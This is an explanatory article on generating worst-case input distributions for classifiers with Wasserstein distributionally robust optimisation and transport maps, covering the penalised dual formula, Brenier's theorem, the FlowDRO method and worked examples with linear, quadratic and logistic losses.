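# Generating worst-case input distributions with transport maps, for robust learning and for testing classifiers

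## What is a worst-case input distribution, and why would anyone want to sample from one?

A worst-case input distribution is a probability distribution that makes a model's average error as large as possible while staying close to the ordinary distribution of inputs. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a field between operations research and statistics that studies decisions whose results depend on a probability distribution nobody knows exactly. For most of the field's history, researchers mainly wanted to calculate how bad the average result could get. Since 2023, a group at Georgia Tech and Duke University has worked on producing the distribution itself, in a form that lets engineers draw new examples and inspect the inputs that would cause large errors.

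The reference distribution, P, is the distribution of ordinary inputs. In practice, researchers know it only through a sample, such as a training set. Q denotes a distribution near P, and in particular the worst one, which many papers call the least favorable distribution.

### Loss, and what an average conceals

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, given a picture of a handwritten digit, a classifier may return ten probabilities, one for each digit, which add up to 1. A loss function turns those probabilities and the right answer into a penalty. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. If the picture shows a 7 and the classifier gives "7" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.05 the loss is about 3.00, and it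 grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The expected loss, E_P[ℓ(θ, x)], is the average of this penalty over inputs x drawn from a distribution P, where θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters and ℓ(θ, x) for its loss on x. It depends on the distribution as well as the classifier. Suppose that 95% of the pictures are clean and the classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 on each, while 5% are smudged and the correct digit gets only 0.05. The expected loss is then about 0.16 and the accuracy is 95%. If the same classifier is used with a worse scanner that smudges half of the pictures, the expected loss rises to 1.50 and the accuracy falls to 50%.

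Audits of real systems find the same pattern. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports one subgroup, characterised by support devices, on which a clinical model had an accuracy of 0.91 but a sensitivity of 0.15, meaning that it missed about 85% of the positive cases. Its accuracy was still high because it cleared 98% of the negatives and, as the three figures together imply, only about one case in twelve was positive. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026), which concerns facial recognition in policing, shows how two groups can have identical accuracy but very different rates of false positives and false negatives. One source of such failures is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue, such as the background or the lighting, that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. *CIFA* (2026),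 an audit method for face analysis, looks for subgroups in which such cues combine with demographic attributes to produce errors.

A subgroup audit can find failures only among inputs that somebody has already collected. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that the outcomes that matter most for reliability in autonomous driving, power systems and healthcare come from rare conditions at the edge of the data, which are hard to observe or reproduce. A stress test therefore has to construct these conditions.

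A single worst-case number doesn't show which inputs cause the loss. Suppose an analysis proves that a small shift in the inputs could raise the digit classifier's expected loss from 0.16 to 1.50. That may be reason enough to reject the classifier or to prefer another with a lower figure, but an engineer who wants to repair it can't tell from the 1.50 whether the trouble lies in smudges, thin strokes or 4s that resemble 9s. Nor can she judge whether the inputs behind the figure could ever occur. With a few hundred samples from the worst-case distribution, she can do both, and she can also test a second system on the samples or add them to a training set. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, argues for an explicit distribution mainly because someone has to check whether the adverse scenarios that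 a robust decision protects against are operationally meaningful. A recurring example is the power grid, whose operators have few historical failures to study and would like to know whether some unseen combination of conditions could bring the network down.

### The min-max problem

Distributionally robust optimisation states the search as a contest. For a classifier with parameters θ, it is the problem

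$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\ W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,x)].$$

The inner part holds the classifier fixed and looks for the distribution Q with the highest expected loss among all those within a radius δ of P. The outer part then picks the classifier that minimizes this highest loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2019 tutorial by Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, describes a zero-sum game in which the decision-maker moves first and a fictitious adversary, "nature", replies with a distribution. Stress-testing an existing classifier requires only the inner maximum, while building a more robust one requires both parts.

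The formula is a compromise between two older ones. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, minimises the expected loss under P as if P were correct. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, ignores probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann explain the compromise by the faults of both methods in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). A decision tuned to an estimated P tends to do worse than expected on new data, for the same reason an overfitted model does, while a decision that guards only against the worst value can be too cautious to use.

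In theory, the compromise also brings a guarantee. If the radius δ is large enough for the true distribution to lie within δ of the sample, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss. The radius needed depends on how quickly the sample distribution approaches the true one as the number of points N grows. Kuhn and colleagues cite a rate of N^(−1/m) for inputs with m dimensions, measured in a distance closely related to the one used here. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so at that rate, halving the distance would require 2^784 times as many images. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the actual requirement is less extreme. Even so, δ in image experiments is better read as the severity of a test than as a calibrated margin of statistical error.

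### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Everything now depends on what "close to P" means. The Wasserstein-2 distance measures it by the work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues use the customary picture of two piles of dirt: a plan specifies how much dirt goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second, and the distance comes from the cheapest plan. Formally,

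$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\inf_{\pi}\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y),$$

where π ranges over all plans that carry P onto Q. The cost of moving a unit of mass is the square of the distance it travels.

For example, let P put half its mass at 0 and half at 10 on a line, and let Q put half at 1 and half at 17. One plan moves 0 to 1 and 10 to 17, at a mean squared distance of (1 + 49)/2 = 25. The crossed plan moves 0 to 17 and 10 to 1, at (289 + 81)/2 = 185. Any plan that splits the mass falls between these two figures, so the minimum is 25 and the Wasserstein-2 distance is its square root, 5. Q is therefore within a radius of 5 of P even though one point moves by 1 and the other by 7, because the radius limits the average squared distance over the whole distribution rather than the distance each point moves.

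The main alternatives are the φ-divergences, of which the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the best known. They compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point and ignore the distance between points. In the example, P and Q have no point in common, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is infinite. It would still be infinite if Q's points were at 0.001 and 10.001, where the Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.001. A search within a Kullback–Leibler limit around a training set can therefore only reweight the training examples, so it never produces new inputs such as the slightly rotated or dimmed pictures a camera might take later.

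*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) gives an example with photographs. It takes a low-contrast copy of an image as the reference and summarises each picture by its histogram of grey levels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true image and the reference is 5.05, while a version too dark to make out scores only 2.33. Any limit on the divergence that is large enough to include the true image therefore also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages distances rather than squared distances, places the true image closer to the reference, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

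In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) accept that Wasserstein limits allow new inputs where φ-divergences do not, but they object that the resulting search is hard and that the usual shortcuts let in distributions unlike the real data. Better computing would not fully answer this objection, because Wasserstein distance is only as meaningful as the underlying distance between individual inputs. Two images can be close pixel by pixel even when only one is realistic.

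### Moving inputs with a map

A transport map T is a function that sends each input x to a new input T(x). If x follows the distribution P, the distribution of T(x) is called the pushforward of P under T, written T#P. In the 2026 tutorial's example, P describes a shop's daily sales and T(x) = x + 10, so T#P describes the same shop selling ten more units every day. The transport cost of a map is the mean squared distance between x and T(x). For this shift it is 100, and the Wasserstein-2 distance between the old and new distributions is 10.

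Given a map T, we can sample from the shifted distribution T#P by drawing an ordinary input from P and applying T, without writing down a formula for T#P. Under a condition on P, the inner maximum of the min-max problem becomes a search for the most harmful T.

An adversarial example, an older idea in machine learning, is an existing input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Typically, it is a photograph with an added pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. Adversarial training fits a model to such inputs to try to make it more robust. The standard attacks change each input separately, each under the same limit, whereas a worst-case distribution has one limit for the whole population.

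### From worst-case values to worst-case samples

The field began in 1958, when Herbert Scarf asked how many newspapers a seller should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf solved the problem for the least favourable demand distribution with that mean and variance. Later work took the same approach for decades, although very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Gao and Kleywegt note that the worst case in Scarf's problem puts all its probability on just two levels of demand, and that the order that guards against it does poorly under more likely conditions. Limiting how far the distribution could be from the observed data was one way to avoid this problem.

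Researchers had proposed Wasserstein limits by 2007, but the early methods needed heavy computation and were not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) showed in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that, for a broad class of losses, the worst-case value can be found by solving a finite convex program, which standard software does reliably, and in some cases a linear program. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, extended the theory to far more general inputs, including random processes that unfold over time, such as an insurer's reserves. They reduced the search over all nearby distributions to a one-dimensional problem. Gao and Kleywegt released a very similar result within days and also described the form of the worst-case distribution. If a worst case exists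 for N training examples, there is one that occupies at most N + 1 points. Each example moves to a single new point, except possibly one, whose mass splits between two.

That structure makes the value computable, but it is a poor basis for generating samples. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the number of unknowns in the standard linear program grows with the square of the number of examples. They use roughly 5,000 pictures per digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which means about 25 million unknowns for each digit. The solution also maps only the training pictures. Their method, FlowDRO, represents the map as a sequence of neural networks, which can be applied to pictures outside the training set. They describe it as the first use of flow-based models, which gradually transform one distribution into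 another, to find worst-case distributions.

FlowDRO concentrates on the inner maximum for a given classifier. In December 2025 Cheng and colleagues, a group that includes two of FlowDRO's four authors, addressed the whole min-max problem. Their procedure updates the classifier and the moved training examples in the same loop, and trains a neural network to reproduce the movement so that it can be applied to new inputs. They tested it on simulated data, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 2026 tutorial by Cheng, Zhu and Xie brings the approach back to operations research with an example that generates adverse daily returns on six investment funds. Wen and Yang have proposed an alternative that drops the Wasserstein limit. They search among the distributions that a generative model, such as the diffusion models used in image generators, can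 produce while still reconstructing the original data well.

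## How does a search over distributions become a search for a map?

For an engineer who already has a classifier to test, only the inner half of the min-max problem remains:

$$\max_{Q:\ W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(x)],$$

where ℓ(x) is short for that classifier's loss ℓ(θ, x). The unknown here is an entire distribution, and the candidates form an infinite-dimensional set. The method puts a price on distance in place of the limit, swaps the distribution for a map, and arrives at a separate small problem for each input.

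In a toy case that is easy to check by hand, a forecaster always predicts 0, the outcome x follows a standard normal distribution P, and the loss is half the squared error, ℓ(x) = x²/2. The expected loss under P is 0.5. The problem is to find the highest expected loss among distributions within a radius of δ = 0.5 of P.

### From a limit to a price

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) points out that the problem is convex, despite having infinitely many dimensions. The expected loss is linear in Q, so an even mixture of two distributions has an expected loss equal to the average of theirs. The set of allowed distributions is convex because mixing two transport plans that each have a transport cost of at most δ² gives a plan for the mixture that also has a cost of at most δ². In a convex problem, every local optimum is a global one, and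 Lagrange multipliers can usually replace the constraints with penalties in the objective.

Let λ ≥ 0 be the price of a unit of squared distance, and consider the expression

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]-\lambda\left(W_2(Q,P)^2-\delta^2\right).$$

For any Q within the radius, the bracket is zero or negative, so the expression is at least as large as the expected loss under Q. Its maximum over all distributions, near or far, is therefore an upper bound on the constrained maximum, whatever λ may be. Now write λ = 1/(2γ) and drop the term δ²/(2γ), which doesn't depend on Q. What remains is the penalised problem,

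$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(x)]-\frac{1}{2\gamma}W_2(Q,P)^2 .$$

If a solution of the penalised problem lies at a distance r from P, it is also the worst case among all distributions within r of P. Any distribution within r that had a higher expected loss would have a penalty no larger than the solution's, so its penalised objective would also be higher, which is impossible because the solution maximises that objective. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, relied on this link to fix the multiplier instead of prescribing a radius. Xu and colleagues do the same in FlowDRO, where they choose γ and the calculation determines the radius.

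### Replacing the distribution with a map

If Q is the pushforward of P under a map T, its expected loss is the average of ℓ(T(x)) over ordinary inputs x. That suggests a second problem, in which the unknown is T and the price applies to the map's own transport cost:

$$\max_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\ell(T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\right].$$

The penalised problem penalises the least movement needed to turn P into Q, while the map problem penalises the movement made by T. The FlowDRO paper proves (Proposition 2.2) that if P has a density, the two problems have the same maximum and a solution of either one yields a solution of the other. F(Q) denotes the penalised objective and J(T) the map objective. The proof needs an inequality in each direction.

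Take any map T with a finite mean squared output. Pairing each x with T(x) is one plan for carrying P onto T#P. The Wasserstein distance comes from the cheapest plan, so

$$W_2(P,T_{\#}P)^2\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\|T(x)-x\|^2 .$$

The penalty on T in the map problem is therefore at least as large as the penalty on its pushforward T#P in the penalised problem, so J(T) ≤ F(T#P), and no map can score higher than the best distribution.

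The other direction uses a theorem that Yann Brenier published in 1991 on a problem Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, which is to find the map between two distributions with the lowest transport cost. A map must send all the mass at a point to one place, so it may be unable to match the cost of the best plan, which can split that mass. Brenier's theorem shows that when P has a density, for every Q with a finite mean square, some map T_Q carries P onto Q at a transport cost of exactly W₂(P, Q)². Hence J(T_Q) = F(Q), so no distribution can score higher than the best map.

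The two maxima are therefore equal, and the solutions correspond. If T* is a best map, its pushforward T*#P scores at least J(T*) in the penalised problem. This is already the maximum, so T*#P is a worst-case distribution. Conversely, if Q* is a worst-case distribution, Brenier's map from P to Q* scores F(Q*) and is therefore a best map. T* is also an optimal transport map from P to T*#P, since a map to the same distribution with a smaller transport penalty would have scored higher.

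The condition on P matters because a map can send each point to only one place. If P puts all its mass at 0 and Q puts half at −1 and half at 1, no map carries P onto Q. If P is instead spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, a map can send the negative numbers to −1 and the positive ones to 1, with a mean squared distance of 1/3. The condition applies only to P, so Q can still consist of isolated points.

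Searching for a map instead of a distribution makes the problem non-convex. Xu and colleagues show this with a distribution concentrated at a single point. Gradually mixing it with a distribution concentrated at another point changes the expected loss linearly, but moving the mass from the first point to the second makes the expected loss rise and fall with ℓ along the way. Because maps move mass in this second way, a search over them can get stuck at a local maximum. In exchange, a map makes it easy to generate samples, an advantage that the 2026 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues also stresses.

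### Each input on its own

The map problem averages a quantity that depends, for each x, only on x and its own destination T(x). Nothing connects the destination of one input to that of another. With the classifier fixed, the best map can therefore choose each destination separately:

$$T_\gamma(x)=\underset{v}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \left\{\ell(v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2\right\}.$$

This is the proximal map of the negative loss. Its name comes from optimisation, where a proximal step improves an objective while staying near the current position. The best score available from x is

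$$\ell_\gamma(x)=\max_{v}\ \left\{\ell(v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2\right\}.$$

Apart from a change of sign, ℓ_γ is the Moreau envelope of −ℓ. ℓ_γ(x) is never lower than ℓ(x), because staying at x is always allowed and incurs no penalty. Sinha and colleagues call ℓ_γ a robust surrogate for the loss.

For classifiers, the loss depends on the correct label as well as the image. Sinha and colleagues keep the label fixed by putting an infinite penalty on changing it, so an image of a 7 may become any other image but keeps the label 7. The proximal map then takes an image and its label and returns a new image. They also confine changes to one region of an image by putting an infinite penalty on changes everywhere else.

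When the criterion is an expected loss, there is also a shorter proof that doesn't use Brenier's theorem. If a plan from P to any Q sends mass from x to v, the loss at v minus the penalty for moving from x to v is at most ℓ_γ(x), by the definition of ℓ_γ. Averaging over the plan gives F(Q) ≤ E_P[ℓ_γ(x)], and sending each x to T_γ(x) achieves equality. No step requires a density, so the result of Sinha and colleagues holds for any reference distribution P. Brenier's theorem is still useful for criteria that are not averages, such as the median loss. The best destination for one input can then depend on where the others go, in which case the pointwise formula fails. FlowDRO's equivalence still holds because its proof doesn't assume that the criterion is an average.

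Putting back the constant δ²/(2γ) gives the dual formula for the worst-case value:

$$\max_{Q:\ W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma>0}\left\{\frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma}+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\ell_\gamma(x)\right]\right\}.$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound for every γ, by the earlier argument. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the bound is exact at the best γ, and their proof constructs a worst-case distribution. As γ increases, the expression in braces changes at a rate of δ² minus the mean squared distance that T_γ moves the inputs. This rate is zero at the minimum, so the mean squared distance is exactly the permitted δ², and the expected loss of the moved inputs equals the bound. Sometimes an input has several equally good destinations, and the mean squared distance jumps at the minimizing γ. Gao and Kleywegt then mix a map that moves inputs to the nearest of these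 destinations with one that moves them to the farthest, in the proportion that makes the mean squared distance δ².

In the forecaster example with γ = 1/3, the destination of x maximises v²/2 − (3/2)(v − x)². Setting the derivative to zero gives v = 1.5x, so every outcome moves 50% farther from 0. The envelope is 0.75x², which averages 0.75, and adding the constant δ²/(2γ) = 0.375 gives a bound of 1.125. The stretched distribution attains this bound, since its expected loss is 1.5²/2 = 1.125 and its mean squared movement is 0.25, exactly δ². A shift of radius 0.5 can therefore more than double the forecaster's loss. At γ = 1/2 the same expression gives 1.25, a valid but loose bound.

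The formula requires a loss that grows no faster than squared distance. If the forecaster's loss were x⁴, moving mass ten times as far would multiply the squared distance by 100 and the loss by 10,000. An adversary could then make the expected loss as large as it liked by moving a tiny fraction of the mass far enough, so the worst case would be infinite at any positive radius. Gao and Kleywegt make this growth rate the central condition of their theory. On a bounded set of inputs, such as images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the condition holds for any bounded loss.

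### One implicit gradient step

At a destination v in the interior of the input space, a small further move can't improve the score, so the derivative of the score is zero. If the loss is differentiable, that gives

$$T_\gamma(x)-x=\gamma\,\nabla\ell\left(T_\gamma(x)\right).$$

The displacement equals γ times the gradient of the loss at the destination. This gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Xu and colleagues derive the same condition by differentiating the penalised problem in the space of distributions, without assuming that the negative loss is convex.

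Ordinary gradient ascent measures the gradient at the starting point x and moves to x + γ∇ℓ(x). In the forecasting case with γ = 1/3, the gradient at an outcome of 2 is 2, so the step ends at about 2.67. The proximal map uses the gradient at the destination v, so v = x + γ∇ℓ(v). It sends the same outcome to 3, where the gradient is 3 and a third of it equals the move of 1. Numerical analysts call this a backward Euler, or implicit, step. Because v appears on both sides of the equation, a program usually has to find it by repeated approximation. Recovering the ordinary input x from a harmful input v is much easier, because computing v − γ∇ℓ(v) takes only one gradient evaluation.

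The equation also holds at local peaks and low points of the score, so a solution isn't necessarily the best destination. Suppose the gradient of ℓ changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If γ < 1/L, the quadratic penalty curves down more sharply than the loss can curve up, so the score has a single peak, the equation holds only there, and gradient ascent reliably climbs to it. For the forecaster, L = 1, so γ = 1/3 is well within the limit.

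Neural networks do not always satisfy this condition. Sinha and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier trained on MNIST and found that, with the penalty they set on moving an image, the score was strongly concave, and so single-peaked, for 98% of the training images. That network used smooth activation functions, the simple nonlinear operations between its layers. For networks with the common ReLU activation, whose graph has a kink at zero, they prove that finding the best destination is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such case in reasonable time, so in practice programs take a number of gradient steps and use the point they reach.

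### What a finite sample changes

A real training set has no density, because it is a finite set of points. When its n inputs replace P, only the map's values at those inputs matter, and the penalised problem splits into n separate searches, one for each input's new position. The resulting worst-case distribution consists of n points of equal weight.

The constrained problem can need n + 1 points, the most that Gao and Kleywegt's result allows. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues attributes earlier, looser bounds to Wozabal, who showed in 2012 that n + 3 points are enough for continuous bounded losses, and to Owhadi and Scovel, who reduced this to n + 2 in 2017. If the loss is concave, n points are enough.

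An example from the tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, adapted here to squared distance, shows why the extra point can be necessary. The only training input is 0, no input may exceed 2, and the loss is zero up to 1 and then rises linearly to 1 at x = 2. With a radius of 1, the whole point can move only as far as 1, where the loss is still zero. Moving a quarter of the mass to 2 also uses the full allowance, since (1/4) × 4 = 1, but gives an expected loss of 0.25. No map can split a single point this way. If the mass were spread over a narrow interval around 0, a map could send roughly the rightmost quarter to 2 and leave the rest in place. With a density, a single map can therefore reach the constrained worst case as well as the penalised one.

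One of Xu and colleagues' two objections to discrete worst cases is the size of the linear program, which has about n² unknowns for n training points. However, the program in their appendix is for a problem where the best statistical test for deciding which of two classes an input comes from is unknown, whereas stress-testing starts with a fixed classifier. The program finds two worst-case distributions, one for each class, that overlap as much as possible. Its unknowns are the amounts of mass moved from each training point to every other, which is why there are about n² of them. The classes interact because moving one class's mass to a location increases the overlap only if the other class also has mass there.

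With a fixed classifier, that interaction disappears. A set of 5,000 MNIST digits then requires 5,000 independent searches, each over 784 pixel values, and doubling the number of digits only doubles the work. Each search may still be hard for the reasons given above, but the objection about quadratic growth does not apply to the pointwise method. Cheng and colleagues (2025) repeat the complaint about large linear programs, but they are too broad in treating it as a general limitation of discrete methods.

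Xu and colleagues also object that the linear program doesn't handle new inputs. It shifts probability among the training samples, so the test it produces has a defined answer only at those samples. They illustrate this with samples from two bell curves centred at 0 and 2 and a radius of 0.1. Blurring the solution with a Gaussian kernel fills the gaps, but the blurred version is no longer guaranteed to be optimal against the worst case. The objection is sound for this testing problem, and FlowDRO's learned map leaves no such gaps.

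### Does the worst case carry over to new inputs?

Both groups extend the objection to fixed classifiers. Xu and colleagues write that the dual formula can't identify the worst-case distribution and gives no way to sample from it. Cheng and colleagues say that pointwise methods find destinations only for the training samples and need retraining for each new input.

The definition of T_γ(x) contains the loss, γ and the input x but no training points, so it doesn't support either claim. Anyone with the classifier, a new picture and its label can search for the picture's destination without retraining the classifier. In 2017, Sinha and colleagues defined the map for every input and computed it on test data. They searched for each test image's destination at a range of γ values, with 15 gradient steps per search, and recorded the mean squared distance moved. The same procedure produces samples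 from the worst-case distribution when applied to new inputs drawn from P, though the samples are only as accurate as the searches.

The known worst cases are also discrete because the sample is, which is a simpler reason than the method of solution. If P has a density, the loss has a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, and inputs can move freely in any direction, then the worst-case distribution has a density too, even without a neural network to enforce it. This follows from the implicit-step equation, in which a destination v determines its origin, v − γ∇ℓ(v), so two inputs can never land on the same spot and mass can't pile up. Limits on the inputs can break this, as when many pixels reach pure black or white and stop there.

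A learned map is still faster. Fifteen gradient steps require fifteen forward and backward passes through the classifier for every picture, whereas a trained map needs only a forward computation through its own network. Training the map takes time, so its speed matters most to someone who wants many samples against the same classifier. Both methods must be given ordinary inputs and may also need their labels. When training robust MNIST classifiers, Xu and colleagues found it effective to fit a separate network for each of the ten digits, so anyone applying the map has to know the digit first.

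A learned map is also smooth, which matters little when γ < 1/L because the exact map is already continuous. Two inputs then end up at most 1/(1 − γL) times as far apart as they began, which for the forecaster is the factor of 1.5 found earlier. At larger values of γ, the exact map may jump. In the example with inputs limited to 2, setting γ = 2 leaves an input just below 0 where it is and sends one just above 0 to 2. Smoothness then restricts the search, because a continuous network can't copy that jump and has to send some inputs to places in between, where they score lower. An engineer may still want a smooth map because it changes similar pictures in similar ways.

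Any learned map whose transport cost is at most δ² also gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected loss, because the moved inputs form a distribution within the radius. The dual formula gives an upper bound at any γ, which Sinha and colleagues use as a certificate of robustness, but only if the search finds the true maximum for every input. A search that stops on a lower peak underestimates the envelope, so the computed bound may fall below the true worst case. A poorly trained map makes the lower bound less informative, but the bound remains valid.

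## What does the regularisation parameter control?

The regularisation parameter γ controls how strongly the penalised problem discourages moving the inputs. Moving an input by a distance d incurs a penalty of d²/(2γ), so a move increases the objective only if it raises the loss by more than that. Doubling γ halves the penalty. How far the inputs move also depends on the shape of the loss, so the same γ can produce a tiny shift with one classifier and a very large one with another. Three losses that can be solved by hand show why.

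### A linear loss

Let ℓ(v) = w·v for a fixed vector w. The gradient is w everywhere, so the implicit-step equation of the previous section, T_γ(x) − x = γ∇ℓ(T_γ(x)), gives

$$T_\gamma(x)=x+\gamma w .$$

When the loss is linear with gradient w, every input shifts by the same vector, γw. The transport cost is γ²|w|², so the radius is γ|w|, and the expected loss rises by w·γw = γ|w|². The penalty, γ²|w|²/(2γ) = γ|w|²/2, offsets half of this increase. The 2026 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues illustrates this case with a round cloud of points in the plane and a loss equal to the first coordinate. The worst-case cloud is the same cloud moved to the right by γ.

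In terms of the radius, the loss rises by δ|w|, so its rate of increase with respect to the squared radius δ² is |w|/(2δ), which equals 1/(2γ). The rate is also 1/(2γ) for other losses, because the dual formula gives the worst-case loss as a minimum over γ of δ²/(2γ) plus a term that doesn't contain δ. For example, if γ = 4 corresponds to the chosen radius, increasing δ² by 0.1 would raise the worst-case loss by about 0.0125.

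*Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* (2025) extends the linear case to two-stage decisions, where a planner makes a second choice after learning the uncertain quantity. The loss is the largest of many linear functions, and each data point shifts by γ times the slope of one of them. A function with slope π gives a net gain of γ|π|²/2, so a larger γ favours steeper functions. Doubling γ doubles the shift, or more than doubles it if the point switches to a steeper function.

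### A quadratic loss

Now let ℓ(v) = av²/2 for a single number v, with a > 0. The forecaster of the previous section is the case a = 1. The implicit-step equation becomes v − x = γav, so

$$T_\gamma(x)=\frac{x}{1-\gamma a}.$$

This map stretches the distribution away from zero. For the forecaster, γ = 0.5 doubles every outcome, γ = 0.9 multiplies it by 10 and γ = 0.99 by 100. At γ = 1/a the v² terms in the loss and the penalty cancel, leaving a score that is linear in v and increases without bound unless x = 0. For larger γ the loss outgrows the penalty, and the penalised problem has no worst case. The condition γ < 1/a is Gao and Kleywegt's growth condition applied to this loss. It requires the multiplier 1/(2γ) to exceed the loss's growth rate relative to squared distance, which here is a/2.

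The constrained problem has no such breakdown. If σ is the root mean square of x, the radius is δ = σγa/(1 − γa), and solving for γ gives

$$\gamma=\frac{\delta}{a(\sigma+\delta)} .$$

This is below 1/a for every radius, and the worst-case loss, a(σ + δ)²/2, is always finite. Large radii correspond to a narrow range of γ. For the forecaster, γ = 0.90 corresponds to a radius of 9 and γ = 0.95 to a radius of 19, so setting γ by hand in this range gives little control over the severity of the test.

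When the input has several coordinates, the distribution is stretched most in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. For example, if the loss is (v₁² + 0.1v₂²)/2, setting γ = 0.9 stretches the first coordinate tenfold and the second by about 10%.

### A classifier's loss near its boundary

For a classifier with two classes, the margin is a signed score that is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. A margin of v means that the correct class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so the cross-entropy loss is

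$$\ell(v)=\log\left(1+e^{-v}\right).$$

The decision boundary is at v = 0, where both classes have a probability of one half. Suppose for now that the input is the margin itself. For an input x > 0, which the classifier gets right, a simple test determines whether the best destination is on the wrong side of the boundary.

An input with margin x can move to a destination v > 0 or to its mirror image −v. The loss is higher at −v by log(1 + e^v) − log(1 + e^(−v)) = v, and the penalty is higher by [(v + x)² − (v − x)²]/(2γ) = 2vx/γ. The extra loss exceeds the extra penalty when x < γ/2, whatever the value of v, so the inputs that cross the boundary are those with margins below γ/2.

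As γ rises from zero, inputs cross the boundary in order of their margins, smallest first. Crossing from x incurs a penalty of at least x²/(2γ), which grows with the square of the distance to the boundary, while the loss at any point on the far side is the same for every input that reaches it.

The implicit-step equation gives the size of each move:

$$x-v=\frac{\gamma}{1+e^{v}} .$$

The right-hand side is γ times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class at the destination. At γ = 2, an input with margin 3 moves only to 2.90, one with margin 1 moves to the boundary, and one with margin 0.5 moves to −0.94. An already misclassified input with margin −2 moves to −3.96. Inputs that were badly misclassified from the start move the most, by distances approaching γ.

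A worst case for cross-entropy isn't a worst case for accuracy. Part of the transport cost comes from making wrong answers more confidently wrong, which raises the expected loss but adds no errors. If the loss were simply 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, inputs that were already wrong would not move. The others would move only as far as the boundary, and only if x²/(2γ) < 1. Gao and Kleywegt observe that a greedy procedure solves problems of this kind, where the aim is to maximise the probability of an event. Here it would move inputs to the boundary, starting with the closest, until the total transport cost reached its limit.

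For a linear classifier with weight vector w, moving the original input by a distance d changes the margin by at most |w|d. The results above then hold with γ|w|² in place of γ, and the inputs that cross the boundary are those within γ|w|/2 of it. Doubling the weights and the intercept doubles this distance without changing any of the classifier's predictions. So at a fixed γ, the test is harsher for the more confident of two classifiers with identical predictions.

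### When an input has several good destinations

In the logistic case, the map is continuous up to γ = 4, and it sends inputs just either side of γ/2 to points just either side of the boundary. It also moves these inputs farther apart. At γ = 3, it multiplies small distances around x = 1.5 by 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4, so it thins out the inputs next to the boundary.

When γ is above 4, the map has a jump. For example, when γ = 5, an input with margin 2.5, exactly γ/2, has two equally good destinations, one on each side of the decision boundary. They solve v = 2.5 tanh(v/2), which gives about 1.78 and −1.78. At 1.78 the loss is 0.156 and the penalty is 0.052. At −1.78 the loss is 1.932 and the penalty is 1.828. The score, which is the loss minus the penalty, is 0.104 at both, compared with 0.079 if the input doesn't move. The boundary, v = 0, also solves the equation, but it is a local minimum with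 a score of only 0.068. The map reduces the margin by about 0.7 for an input slightly above 2.5 and by about 4.3 for one slightly below.

The number 4 comes from the curvature of the loss. The previous section gave γ < 1/L as a condition for a single peak. Cheng and colleagues (2025) use the weaker condition γ < 1/ρ, where ρ is the largest rate at which the slope of the loss can increase along any direction in the input space. This condition is sufficient because only upward bending can create a second peak, and it is weaker because ρ may be much smaller than L. The logistic loss bends upwards most sharply at the boundary, at a rate of 1/4, so its threshold is 4. For the linear loss, ρ is zero and there is no threshold. For the quadratic loss, ρ = a, so the threshold is 1/a, which is also the value of γ at which the worst case ceases to exist.

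A concave loss has a single best destination at every γ, however sharply it curves. A ReLU network can have kinks where the slope of the loss suddenly increases, and no positive γ guarantees a single best destination for such a network.

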